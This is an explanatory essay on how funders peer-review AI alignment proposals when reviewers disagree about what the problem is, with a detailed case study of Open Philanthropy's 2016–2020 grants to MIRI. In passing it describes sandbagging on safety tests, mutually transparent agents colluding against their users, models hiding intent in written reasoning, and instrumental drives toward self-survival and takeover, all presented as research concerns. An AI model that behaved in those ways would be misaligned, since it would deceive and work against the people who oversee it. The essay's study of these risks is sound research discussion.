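# Reviewing alignment research proposals when reviewers disagree about what the problem is

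## What are the reviewers disagreeing about?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their designers or users intend. Grants fund much of this work, and many funders choose among applicants by peer review, in which experts read and score each proposal. Alignment experts often disagree about what could go wrong with advanced AI, so two careful reviewers can agree on what a proposal would achieve and still disagree about whether to fund it.

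Even the definition of alignment varies. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, defines alignment as making or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values". It notes that other authors use definitions that aren't equivalent to this one, and it doesn't claim that its own is better.

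Review usually begins with a call, a public invitation to apply for money. The call has a remit, a published statement of which research the funder will consider. Applicants respond with a research proposal, which sets out a question, a method, the people, the cost and how the results would be useful. The funder's staff remove proposals outside the remit. A few reviewers then independently read and score each remaining proposal, say from 1 to 10. The panel mean is the average of all the reviewers' scores for one proposal. In many schemes, a panel then meets to discuss the scores and rank the proposals, and the funder pays from the top of the list until the money runs out. The score or rank at that point is the funding line.

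Much of the data on scoring comes from machine-learning conferences, which review papers much as funders review proposals. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 round of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. Each paper went to an area chair and at least three reviewers, who scored it on a ten-point scale, and the area chairs settled the decisions in video calls with the programme chairs. Grant reviewers, unlike conference reviewers, don't have a finished result to assess. They have to guess at the result and then judge what it would be worth, so their opinions about the problem can affect their scores more.

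A proposal can have a mean score of 6 because all four reviewers gave it a 6, or because two scored it high and two scored it low. A list ranked by mean score places these two proposals together and hides the difference.

### Rival views of the problem

A problem framing is a view of what could go wrong with alignment, why, and what would count as progress. Three framings account for much of the disagreement, though many researchers hold parts of more than one.

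Agent foundations researchers study mathematically how an idealised agent should form beliefs and make decisions, as a route to alignment. They fear that a capable system might pursue a goal nobody meant to give it, and they doubt that anyone can rule this out without exact definitions of "goal" and "belief" for a machine. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone that could carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, a drone with a faulty map could set the pizza down in traffic. Levine asks for definitions precise enough that someone could measure a system's goals and beliefs, or find that it has none. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a programme on questions of this kind, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, sent that programme to outside reviewers.

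A typical proposal might address one of Levine's open problems, in which two programs that can read each other's source code play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both would do better if both cooperated. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this, so it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate.

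A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Levine lists as an open question how long a proof two FairBots must be able to search for before they cooperate, and an applicant might ask for two years' salary to find an explicit bound. Progress would mean proving a theorem. The work relates to alignment because AI agents are starting to deal with one another, and Levine warns that agents this transparent to each other could also collude against the people they serve.

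Other researchers start from the systems that companies train and sell now, which are large neural networks that learn from data. They think of failure as a trained model behaving in ways its developers did not intend and did not catch in testing. They prefer experiments, such as testing for dangerous abilities or studying what goes on inside a network (interpretability). Some fear that future systems will escape human control and study present ones as stand-ins, while others want today's products to work. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with models that fail on corrupted or unusual inputs. They argue against defining the field by existential risk, partly because that could shut out people who work on safety for other reasons. Their search ended in November 2023 and left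 out the online forums where much of the discussion of future systems takes place, so their review probably understates how much of the field is concerned with those systems.

A typical proposal in this framing would tackle sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a safety test. One team trains several models to hide a skill, and a second team tries to uncover it. The proposal measures progress by the share of hidden skills the second team finds.

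Researchers in AI ethics and closely related sociotechnical fields study a model together with the institutions that use it and the people it affects. Their main concern is present harm and who bears it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers often trace failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems whose old inequities the technology encodes and scales up. Ethics researchers' preferred work includes audits, design together with the people affected, and rules for accountability. For example, applicants proposing to audit a police force's facial-recognition software would compare error rates by skin colour, interview people the software had misidentified, and ask whether those people had any means of appeal. Better accuracy might not count as progress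 if it made unjust policing more efficient.

Besides competing for money, these framings can conflict over the research itself. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort the field a little differently, by what people want from an aligned system: that it reliably does its task, that it does not worsen harmful social trends, or that it does not take control from humans. They argue that one piece of research can advance one of these aims and set back another. For example, a reviewer worried about misinformation will welcome work that makes language models invent fewer facts, but a reviewer worried about takeover may object because it makes the system more competent without making its aims any safer. Similarly, when training removes objectionable content from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, the developer sees better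 behaviour, but the model may have learned to hide its intent. Jha and colleagues concede that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several aims at once. They show that conflicts can arise but not how common they are, and they leave it to future experiments to find out how often more truthful models are also better schemers.

Jha and colleagues argue that researchers frame the problem differently because they disagree about facts, which evidence could settle, rather than about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they reason, so researchers who put other aims first must find it implausible. This doesn't quite follow, since someone could find takeover plausible and still think that no research available now would help. But beliefs clearly play a part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters, one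 that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems with quite different final goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Some low scores for proposals about takeover may therefore come from reviewers who have never heard the argument behind them.

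Reviewers who know each other's arguments can still reject them. Roytburg and Miller describe two standing complaints. Ethics researchers say that attention to remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from people who suffer harm now. Safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model. A reviewer with the first complaint would give a proposal a low mark for importance, and a reviewer with the second would give it a low mark for method.

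### From framings to scores

A funder looking at the score sheet sees only numbers, which can differ for several reasons, including how reviewers frame the problem. Some of the variation is noise, meaning it reflects neither the proposal nor a stable view held by the reviewer. For example, a reviewer might give a proposal a 7 in the morning but would have given it a 5 in the evening.

Reviewers who share a framing can also judge quality differently. Two reviewers may both want the FairBot bound, but one may think the applicant's method of proof will fail. They may even agree on every criterion but give different overall scores. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a study in which people at the NeurIPS 2022 conference rated the quality of reviews, separately estimates how leniently people scored and how differently they combined scores on single criteria into an overall score.

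Framing disagreement is a difference in scores that arises because reviewers frame the problem differently. Both reviewers may expect the applicant to find the bound, but one thinks it would be a step towards safe AI agents and the other thinks nothing useful would follow from it.

A simple model helps to keep the causes apart:

score = quality + reviewer leniency + fit with the reviewer's framing + noise

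Quality is what all the reviewers would credit. Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score high or low regardless of the proposal. Fit is what a reviewer adds or subtracts depending on whether the proposal addresses the problem as that reviewer sees it. Noise is everything else. One weakness of the model is that it has no separate term for considered disagreements about quality between reviewers who share a framing of the problem, so it counts them as noise.

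This model extends one that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to the 2014 NeurIPS scores. They split each score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, an offset for the reviewer, and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper, which they attributed to differing expertise or perspective. The common part and the personal opinion varied by about the same amount, and the offset varied much less. Their "opinion" term combines fit with noise. Conference scores alone are not enough to separate the two, because they don't record what each reviewer thinks the field is for.

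Suppose that reviewers 1 and 2 hold framing X, reviewers 3 and 4 hold framing Y, and all four score two proposals.

| | Reviewer 1 (X) | Reviewer 2 (X) | Reviewer 3 (Y) | Reviewer 4 (Y) | Panel mean | Score variance | Variance between framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12.5 | 12.25 |
| Proposal B | 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 12.5 | 0 |

Score variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the panel mean. For proposal A the distances are 4, 3, −4 and −3, their squares add up to 50, and the variance is 12.5. Replacing each score with its pair's average, 9.5 for X and 2.5 for Y, shows how much of that variance lies between the framings. Both averages are 3.5 from the panel mean, so 3.5 squared, or 12.25, lies between the framings and only 0.25 lies inside the pairs. For proposal B both pairs average 6, so the whole 12.5 lies inside the pairs.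 A funder who saw only the mean and the variance could not tell A from B.

The difference matters for the choice of reviewers. If scores follow the pattern of proposal A, replacing one Y reviewer with another X reviewer raises the expected panel mean from 6 to 7.75, and the opposite swap lowers it to 4.25. Adding reviewers normally averages out noise, but with proposal A the mean would still mostly reflect whom the funder had invited.

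Even so, the neat split over proposal A does not prove that framing caused it. The split could be due to chance. Four people can form two pairs in three ways, and with scores of 10, 9, 2 and 3, the variance between the pairs is 12.25, 0.25 or 0. If framing had no effect, grouping the reviewers by framing would still produce the largest of these one time in three. Another possibility is that reviewers 1 and 2 mark generously, or that they know the methods better and see merit that the others miss. The model has eleven unknowns (one quality, four leniencies, two fits and four noise terms) and only four scores from which to estimate them. Cortes and Lawrence had a milder version of this problem, with about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers. They treated the unknowns as draws from probability distributions and estimated the spread of those distributions across the whole conference.

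Having the same four people score a second proposal, from framing Y, would help. If they give 10, 9, 2 and 3 again, leniency is the likely cause. If they give 3, 2, 9 and 10, each reviewer averages either 5.5 or 6.5 over the two proposals, so leniency cannot explain the split and fit looks more likely. Expertise would still be a possible explanation until someone read the written reviews.

A large dataset does not settle the cause either. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers 50,289 papers submitted between 2021 and 2026 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Among papers with an average score near 5, the acceptance rate averaged 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured. Those are the extremes; in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage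 points. Xu and colleagues tested simple versions of several explanations, including scoring habits, reviewer expertise and an influx of weak papers, and found support for none. They conclude that the recorded score cannot show whether a topic deserved to be treated differently.

### Evidence from alignment and its neighbours

A better design would ask separately how much success would matter and how likely it is, since reviewers' framing of the problem should mostly affect their answers to the first question. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design, but for whole research areas instead of proposals. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked in academia, and most came from machine learning or computer science. They rated only the areas they knew, from a list of 105 in "AI reliability and security",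 which includes much of technical alignment.

Each area received marks from 1 to 5 for agreement with two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability statement was that a further $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

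Respondents disagreed most about verifiable AI architectures, designs that let someone prove that a system meets safety requirements. Among twelve raters, the variance was 2.97 on tractability and 2.63 on importance, an average of 2.80. If six of the twelve had answered 1 and the other six 5, the survey's formula would have given about 4.4. Among the ten most disputed areas, the variance on importance alone was highest for feature and circuit analysis (2.95, from seven raters), a branch of interpretability that looks for the parts of a network behind a given behaviour. Respondents disagreed much less about detecting hidden abilities, the subject of the sandbagging proposal, where the average variance was 0.29 among sixteen raters.

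This could mean that critics of mathematical approaches doubt the work will succeed more than they doubt its purpose. Causal incentives, another area in the survey's theory category, was also among the ten most disputed, again with more dispute over tractability. But decision theory and embedded agency, the areas closest to agent foundations, were not on that list, and they received middling average marks on both questions. Each area had only seven to twelve raters, so one person changing their mind could change the variance considerably. The survey also did not ask respondents which framing they held, so it does not explain why they disagreed.

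The survey's design also kept some disagreement out of the results. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately omitted sociotechnical research, and they excluded every area under fairness, accountability and ethics from the analysis because too few people had rated it. The variances also don't reflect the views of any sceptics about theory who skipped the theory section. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year horizon counts against research whose benefits are expected later.

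Roytburg and Miller studied the distance between safety and ethics researchers by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from the two fields, published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. (Jha and colleagues cite the study as evidence about citations, but it measures co-authorship.) Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were shuffled at random. The best-connected 1% of authors carried 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. However, the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is a feature of the network as a whole. Among authors with at least two papers, 51.0% had work that matched keywords from both fields, which also suggests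 a narrower gulf.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model grade 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers on how far each engaged with the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 set the two agendas side by side, 59 tried to join them and 32 attacked the other side. The attacks appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. The grades are rough, since the two researchers' own labels agreed only modestly with the model's until they had read its reasons and revised some of their judgements. Disengagement is also weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on chip security has little reason to mention hiring bias. The study also found concerns that both fields share, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance.

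Neither study looked at review scores. Their findings make it likely that a reviewer from one community has seldom worked with the other, but they don't show that the reviewer would give the other community's proposals lower scores. Jha and colleagues want major conferences to build separate reviewer pools for separate ideas of alignment, and they cite Roytburg and Miller in support, but Roytburg and Miller want mixed panels. Separate pools would make scores agree more, since proposal A would go only to reviewers 1 and 2. However, a funder would still have to decide how much money each pool could spend, and the disagreement about framing would move to that decision.

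## What happened when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to decide how much money to give it. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI until 2013, when it turned to full-time technical research, mostly on agent foundations. Most of the reviewers didn't share MIRI's framing of the alignment problem. Both organisations published much of their reasoning, so this is probably the best-documented case of its kind.

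Open Philanthropy was considering general support, which MIRI could spend as it liked, so the reviewers had no proposal to score, unlike reviewers in an ordinary grant round. Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI's future work from MIRI's recent papers.

### The papers and the reviewers

Open Philanthropy found MIRI especially hard to evaluate because its work often didn't fit any academic subfield and few outsiders had the right background. Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, led the investigation. MIRI sent him five results from the previous 18 months it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see what an extra hire might contribute and partly to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

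One paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", was about a program that must decide whether to install a new version of itself. The program could require a proof that the new version is safe. But the new version will have to check proofs about its own successor, and Gödel's theorems imply that no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The paper gave a partial solution in HOL, a logic used in theorem-proving software. Each version accepts proofs from a slightly weaker one, and the chain can be as long as you like if you assume that large enough infinite sets exist.

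The other four results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but nobody has had time to work out. For example, a sensible reasoner who hasn't computed a very distant digit of π would give a probability of about 1/10 to its being 7. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to assign such probabilities while respecting logical relations, so that the probabilities of two incompatible statements never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a way to learn from patterns in computations that have already finished. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

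Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were external reviewers. All four advisors had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. That paper deals with accidents in machine-learning systems, so the advisors brought their own framing of the problem.

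Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda and had many conversations with its staff. Once the reviews were in, Dewey, Beckstead, executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to discuss them.

### Separate questions about progress and relevance

Open Philanthropy asked separately about the quality of the work and its relevance to AI risk. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reprinted an email in which Beckstead explained the plan (Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). The external reviewers would judge the argument, its novelty and its difficulty. They would also judge whether it improved understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", which is reasoning by a system that can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Beckstead specified that they would not judge whether the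 work reduced AI risk.

The advisors had to judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of what they thought of that agenda, and how much it would help with AI risk to have more results like these. Only the second judgment should depend on whether an advisor shared MIRI's framing.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five external and four by advisors. On the advisors' form, Open Philanthropy first asked whether the obstacle that concerned MIRI was real, then how far the paper would help if it were, and finally how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safe AI.

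| Paper | External reviewers on quality | Advisors on progress, if the obstacle is real | Advisors on overall promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately | A meaningful step (one advisor); advances a natural approach (the other) | Fairly typical (one); less promising than usual (the other) |
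| Inductive Coherence | Neither reviewer was much impressed | Little | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| Asymptotic Convergence | An expert could repeat it in a couple of weeks (one reviewer); a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two (the other) | Very little | One or other of the same two ratings |

The disagreement over the HOL paper was almost purely about framing. One advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual. This advisor expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it was useful, so limits on what a system can prove about itself would seldom matter. The other advisor also doubted that the obstacle was real, but thought most safety research rested on speculative assumptions about future AI, and so rated the paper about as highly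 as other proposals.

Framing explains less of the low marks for the other two papers, because the advisors thought these papers would do little to overcome the obstacle even if it were real. The advisor who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" objected that it described what a system would eventually believe given unlimited time, with little about a system that thinks for a while and then acts.

However, the advisors weren't sure what MIRI thought the obstacle was. The same advisor gave no answer when asked how MIRI related the work to AI risk, and the advisor on "Asymptotic Convergence" wrote, "I'm not entirely sure what obstacles MIRI has in mind", before guessing at several. A reviewer has to know what problem the work is meant to solve to judge it on its own terms, and these papers barely mentioned safety.

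The external reviewers sometimes disagreed for reasons unrelated to AI risk. One thought that "Asymptotic Convergence" should have used an existing framework for learning from delayed feedback, and listed nine relevant works. The other thought the setting was so new that there was no earlier work to build on.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. Based on its advisors' discussion, it judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student could do without a supervisor in one to three years. The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its overall view of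 the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative".

### Why MIRI got a third of the larger grant

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money concerned the limits of the review. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy could find few people clearly qualified to check its judgement. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest of the four advisors, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought he might understand the case better than the others did. Another possible explanation is that people who find a problem promising keep thinking about it for longer.

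Another reason for the grant was that other funders were less likely to support MIRI than to support most of Open Philanthropy's other options, so the money would make more difference if the agenda turned out to be valuable. Open Philanthropy also wanted a wider range of approaches in a small field. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard methods, and Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people to study how those methods could go wrong.

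The remaining reasons had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written about the difficulty of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, and it had recently begun a second agenda closer to machine learning. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI should be paid something for that time. But Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

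Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have made a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It said it chose $500,000 largely to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its funding needs.

### MIRI's forecasts and its reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict their results. Soares gave the external reviewers a 20% chance of calling "Inductive Coherence" good, 8% for "Asymptotic Convergence", 25% for "Optimal Predictors" and 10% for the HOL paper. He expected most reviewers to accept the mathematics but to be unsure whether it was hard or what it was for.

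He thought the advisors were more likely to give each paper a good mark on progress towards MIRI's goals than on importance for AI risk. He put the chances at 50% and 15% for the HOL paper, and at 45% and 20% for "Inductive Coherence".

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without a long exchange, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that's right, unfavourable reviews are weak evidence about its progress. But the same argument could be used to dismiss any bad review, and the HOL paper is evidence against it, since an outsider with the right background recognised the paper's merits without a long exchange. Soares had also said he'd be quite surprised if reviewers found "Asymptotic Convergence" to be incorrect. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof but thought it could be repaired. Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax",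 and MIRI published clarifications.

Soares accepted some of the criticism about relevance. He agreed that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and said that MIRI had no plans to build AI out of theorem provers. MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for studying a reasoner that can't work everything out. He attributed most of the disagreement to his beliefs that very capable systems would be much harder to align without a principled understanding of how they reason, and that basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first.

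Soares also replied to the advisor who had offered double Q-learning as a better model of safety research. Double Q-learning corrects the tendency of some learning systems to overestimate how good their situation is. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but he expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. The advisor had compared the research directions, while Soares was asking what a small nonprofit could add.

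MIRI also thought the choice of papers had misled the reviewers. Soares had counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result. He thought the interesting discovery was that the simplest way of respecting logical relations and the simplest way of learning from patterns didn't fit together. External reviewers assessed each paper separately, and he agreed with them that neither was compelling alone. He had also submitted a game theory paper that he gave at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

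Soares later described this as an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn that the papers themselves were weak evidence of MIRI's technical output. By his account, Open Philanthropy's staff took him to mean only that the external reviews would be weak evidence, and they then gave the advisors' reviews significant weight.

Outside readers disagreed about how fair the process was. One donor to MIRI called the comparison with a graduate student unfair, arguing that much of the achievement was in stating the problems precisely enough for anyone to solve them. One of the advisors answered that the reviewers had considered this, and pointed to an external reviewer who doubted that "Inductive Coherence" defined the right properties. A more sceptical reader could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. This reader thought it more likely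 that MIRI was on the wrong track than that so many capable people had failed to understand it.

### Dewey's estimate

Dewey published his own conclusions in a 2017 essay. He focused on "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the part of agent foundations that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. As he understood the argument for this work, people who build advanced AI without such a description will make many design mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Soares called this a decent summary, though he expected most serious flaws to stop a system from working or to be noticed in time.

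Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete theory of this sort to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought that if the work were very promising, more AI researchers would have taken it up. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the work would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place.

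He then halved this to about 10%, because he thought the work would probably be made unnecessary by another approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If this left dangerous gaps, he expected some to cause failures in earlier, weaker systems, in time for researchers to respond. He admitted that some failures might appear only in very powerful systems. Much of the disagreement with MIRI therefore depended on how much warning there would be, which neither side could settle by reading papers.

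Dewey did not treat the researchers' lack of interest as decisive. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had adopted it, so he thought experts could overlook good work from MIRI. He also thought it would be a mistake to give MIRI's view a probability as low as 1%, because its staff had thought so carefully about AI risk. Given a 10% chance of success and few other funders, he wanted the work to continue at about its current size but was ambivalent about paying for more.

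Dewey's 100 hours had not removed every misunderstanding. Partway through the review, he wrote down what he had learned from MIRI, and Soares found many places where Dewey had taken away a different idea from the one Soares meant. Soares blamed himself for not asking Dewey sooner to explain MIRI's views back to him.

### One favourable review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. The renewal came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected, mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had by then written up. Logical induction combines the strengths of the two methods that had seemed incompatible, and it can assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures well before anyone proves or refutes them.

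Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation, both in the field and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. It had not previously found anyone so qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, since it had made several other grants in the area.

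Most of Open Philanthropy's advisors stayed sceptical, but it became more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". An average of the reviewers' scores would have hidden this change. If twelve reviewers had each given MIRI a 4 out of 10 and a thirteenth had given it a 10, the mean would have risen only to about 4.5. Open Philanthropy was asking whether a well-informed expert could see great value in the work, and one such expert was enough to answer that.

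A single enthusiastic review is stronger evidence if the funder asked three qualified researchers than if it asked thirty, and Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant did not include the number. A philosopher of science argued in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* that a grant this large needed a panel of experts and an open call for competing projects. Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning but did not have permission to share it or the reviewer's name.

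The complaint leaves out how much a panel had already done in 2016, and another panel with the same framing might have reached the same verdict. The complaint is harder to answer on openness, because nine of the reviews behind the smaller grant are public but the review that mattered most for the larger grant is not.

Logical induction also offers a rare way to check the 2016 reviewers' judgments. One external reviewer did not believe that the methods and results of "Asymptotic Convergence" would lead to significant future work, but according to MIRI, that paper and "Inductive Coherence" led directly to logical induction. The advisor on "Inductive Coherence" came closer to predicting this, remarking that the difficulty of reconciling the two methods might lead to something more exciting. The review therefore seems to have underestimated MIRI's progress, at least on this line of work. The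 sceptical reader who had defended the review also lost a $1,000 bet about whether Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be more favourable, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

### Later grants and MIRI's change of direction

From 2019 a committee set the size of MIRI's grants. Its members were Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisors who knew the organisations concerned, and Open Philanthropy averaged their votes (MIRI, 2019).

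| Year | Grant | Period | Average per year | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Staff judgement after the full review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | Staff judgement after one very positive review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Committee votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Committee votes |

The grant periods overlap, and the 2019 figure includes money added that November. The four grants total about $14.6 million. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, the 2020 grant covered roughly 60% of the budget MIRI predicted for 2020 and 2021.

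In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, so the larger grants don't mean that it had come to agree with MIRI. They may be due as much to the new way of deciding on grants as to anything MIRI had achieved.

In 2017 MIRI also shifted its main focus from agent foundations to new, engineering-heavy projects, most of which it kept private. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that these had made less concrete progress than MIRI had expected and that it was scaling them back. MIRI continued some agent foundations work, but later made policy and public communication its main focus. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a writer called a research push from 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing.

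The projects that MIRI scaled back in 2020 were not the ones reviewed in 2016, so the cutback does not prove that the reviewers were right. The larger grants do not vindicate agent foundations either, since they were for general support and MIRI spent much of its effort on other work. The history is better evidence of how hard it is to judge an organisation by its past papers, because within about a year of the review, MIRI's main research was work that none of the reviewers had read.

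The advisors' strongest point has held up better. They agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came soon and through deep learning, which has since produced the most capable AI systems. This makes their scenario more likely, but it doesn't show that agent foundations is useless in it. MIRI would reply that systems nobody understands in principle are the ones to worry about. Dewey had said that his own estimate would be most likely to rise if someone used a theory of this kind to explain or prevent a fault in a working AI system.

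## How much of the disagreement is noise, and does discussion remove it?

MIRI's reviewers judged work in a field with few settled standards. Reviewers in established sciences also disagree a great deal, and researchers have studied them far more closely. An alignment funder should expect much of this disagreement even if its reviewers share a framing of the problem.

### What a value of 0.2 means

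The simplest measure of agreement is the correlation between two reviewers' scores across many proposals. It is 1 if the second reviewer's scores rise and fall exactly in step with the first's, and 0 if one set of scores tells you nothing about the other. The intraclass correlation does the same job for any number of reviewers. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between proposals:

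intraclass correlation = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance within proposals)

Variance within proposals is the disagreement among people scoring the same proposal. Reliability usually means the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between proposals. For a single reviewer in grant review, it tends to be about 0.2. At that level, if one reviewer scores a proposal above average, a second will do the same about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

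Averaging reviewers' scores makes them more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has reliability nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.2, the average has a reliability of 0.43 for three reviewers and 0.75 for twelve, which many researchers treat as the threshold for good reliability. Suppose a funder uses three reviewers per proposal, funds the top fifth, and then repeats the review with three new reviewers for each. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 40% of the winners would win again, compared with about 60% with twelve reviewers and 20% if the funder drew lots.

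### How far grant reviewers agree

In *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, Jerrim and de Vries (2020) analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council, the largest funder of social science in the UK. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall grade from 1 to 6. The correlation between two reviewers' grades for the same proposal was about 0.2. The intraclass correlation was 0.17, so 83% of the variation in grades was between reviewers of the same proposal.

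The council also lets applicants nominate reviewers. Of these nominees, 59% gave the top grade, compared with 17% of independent reviewers, and the two groups' grades were almost unrelated (0.07). Panels don't seem to have allowed for this, since proposals with equal grades were equally likely to be funded whether or not one of the grades came from a nominee. If alignment applicants could also nominate reviewers, they could choose someone who shares their framing, and the panel might read that reviewer's enthusiasm as a judgement of quality.

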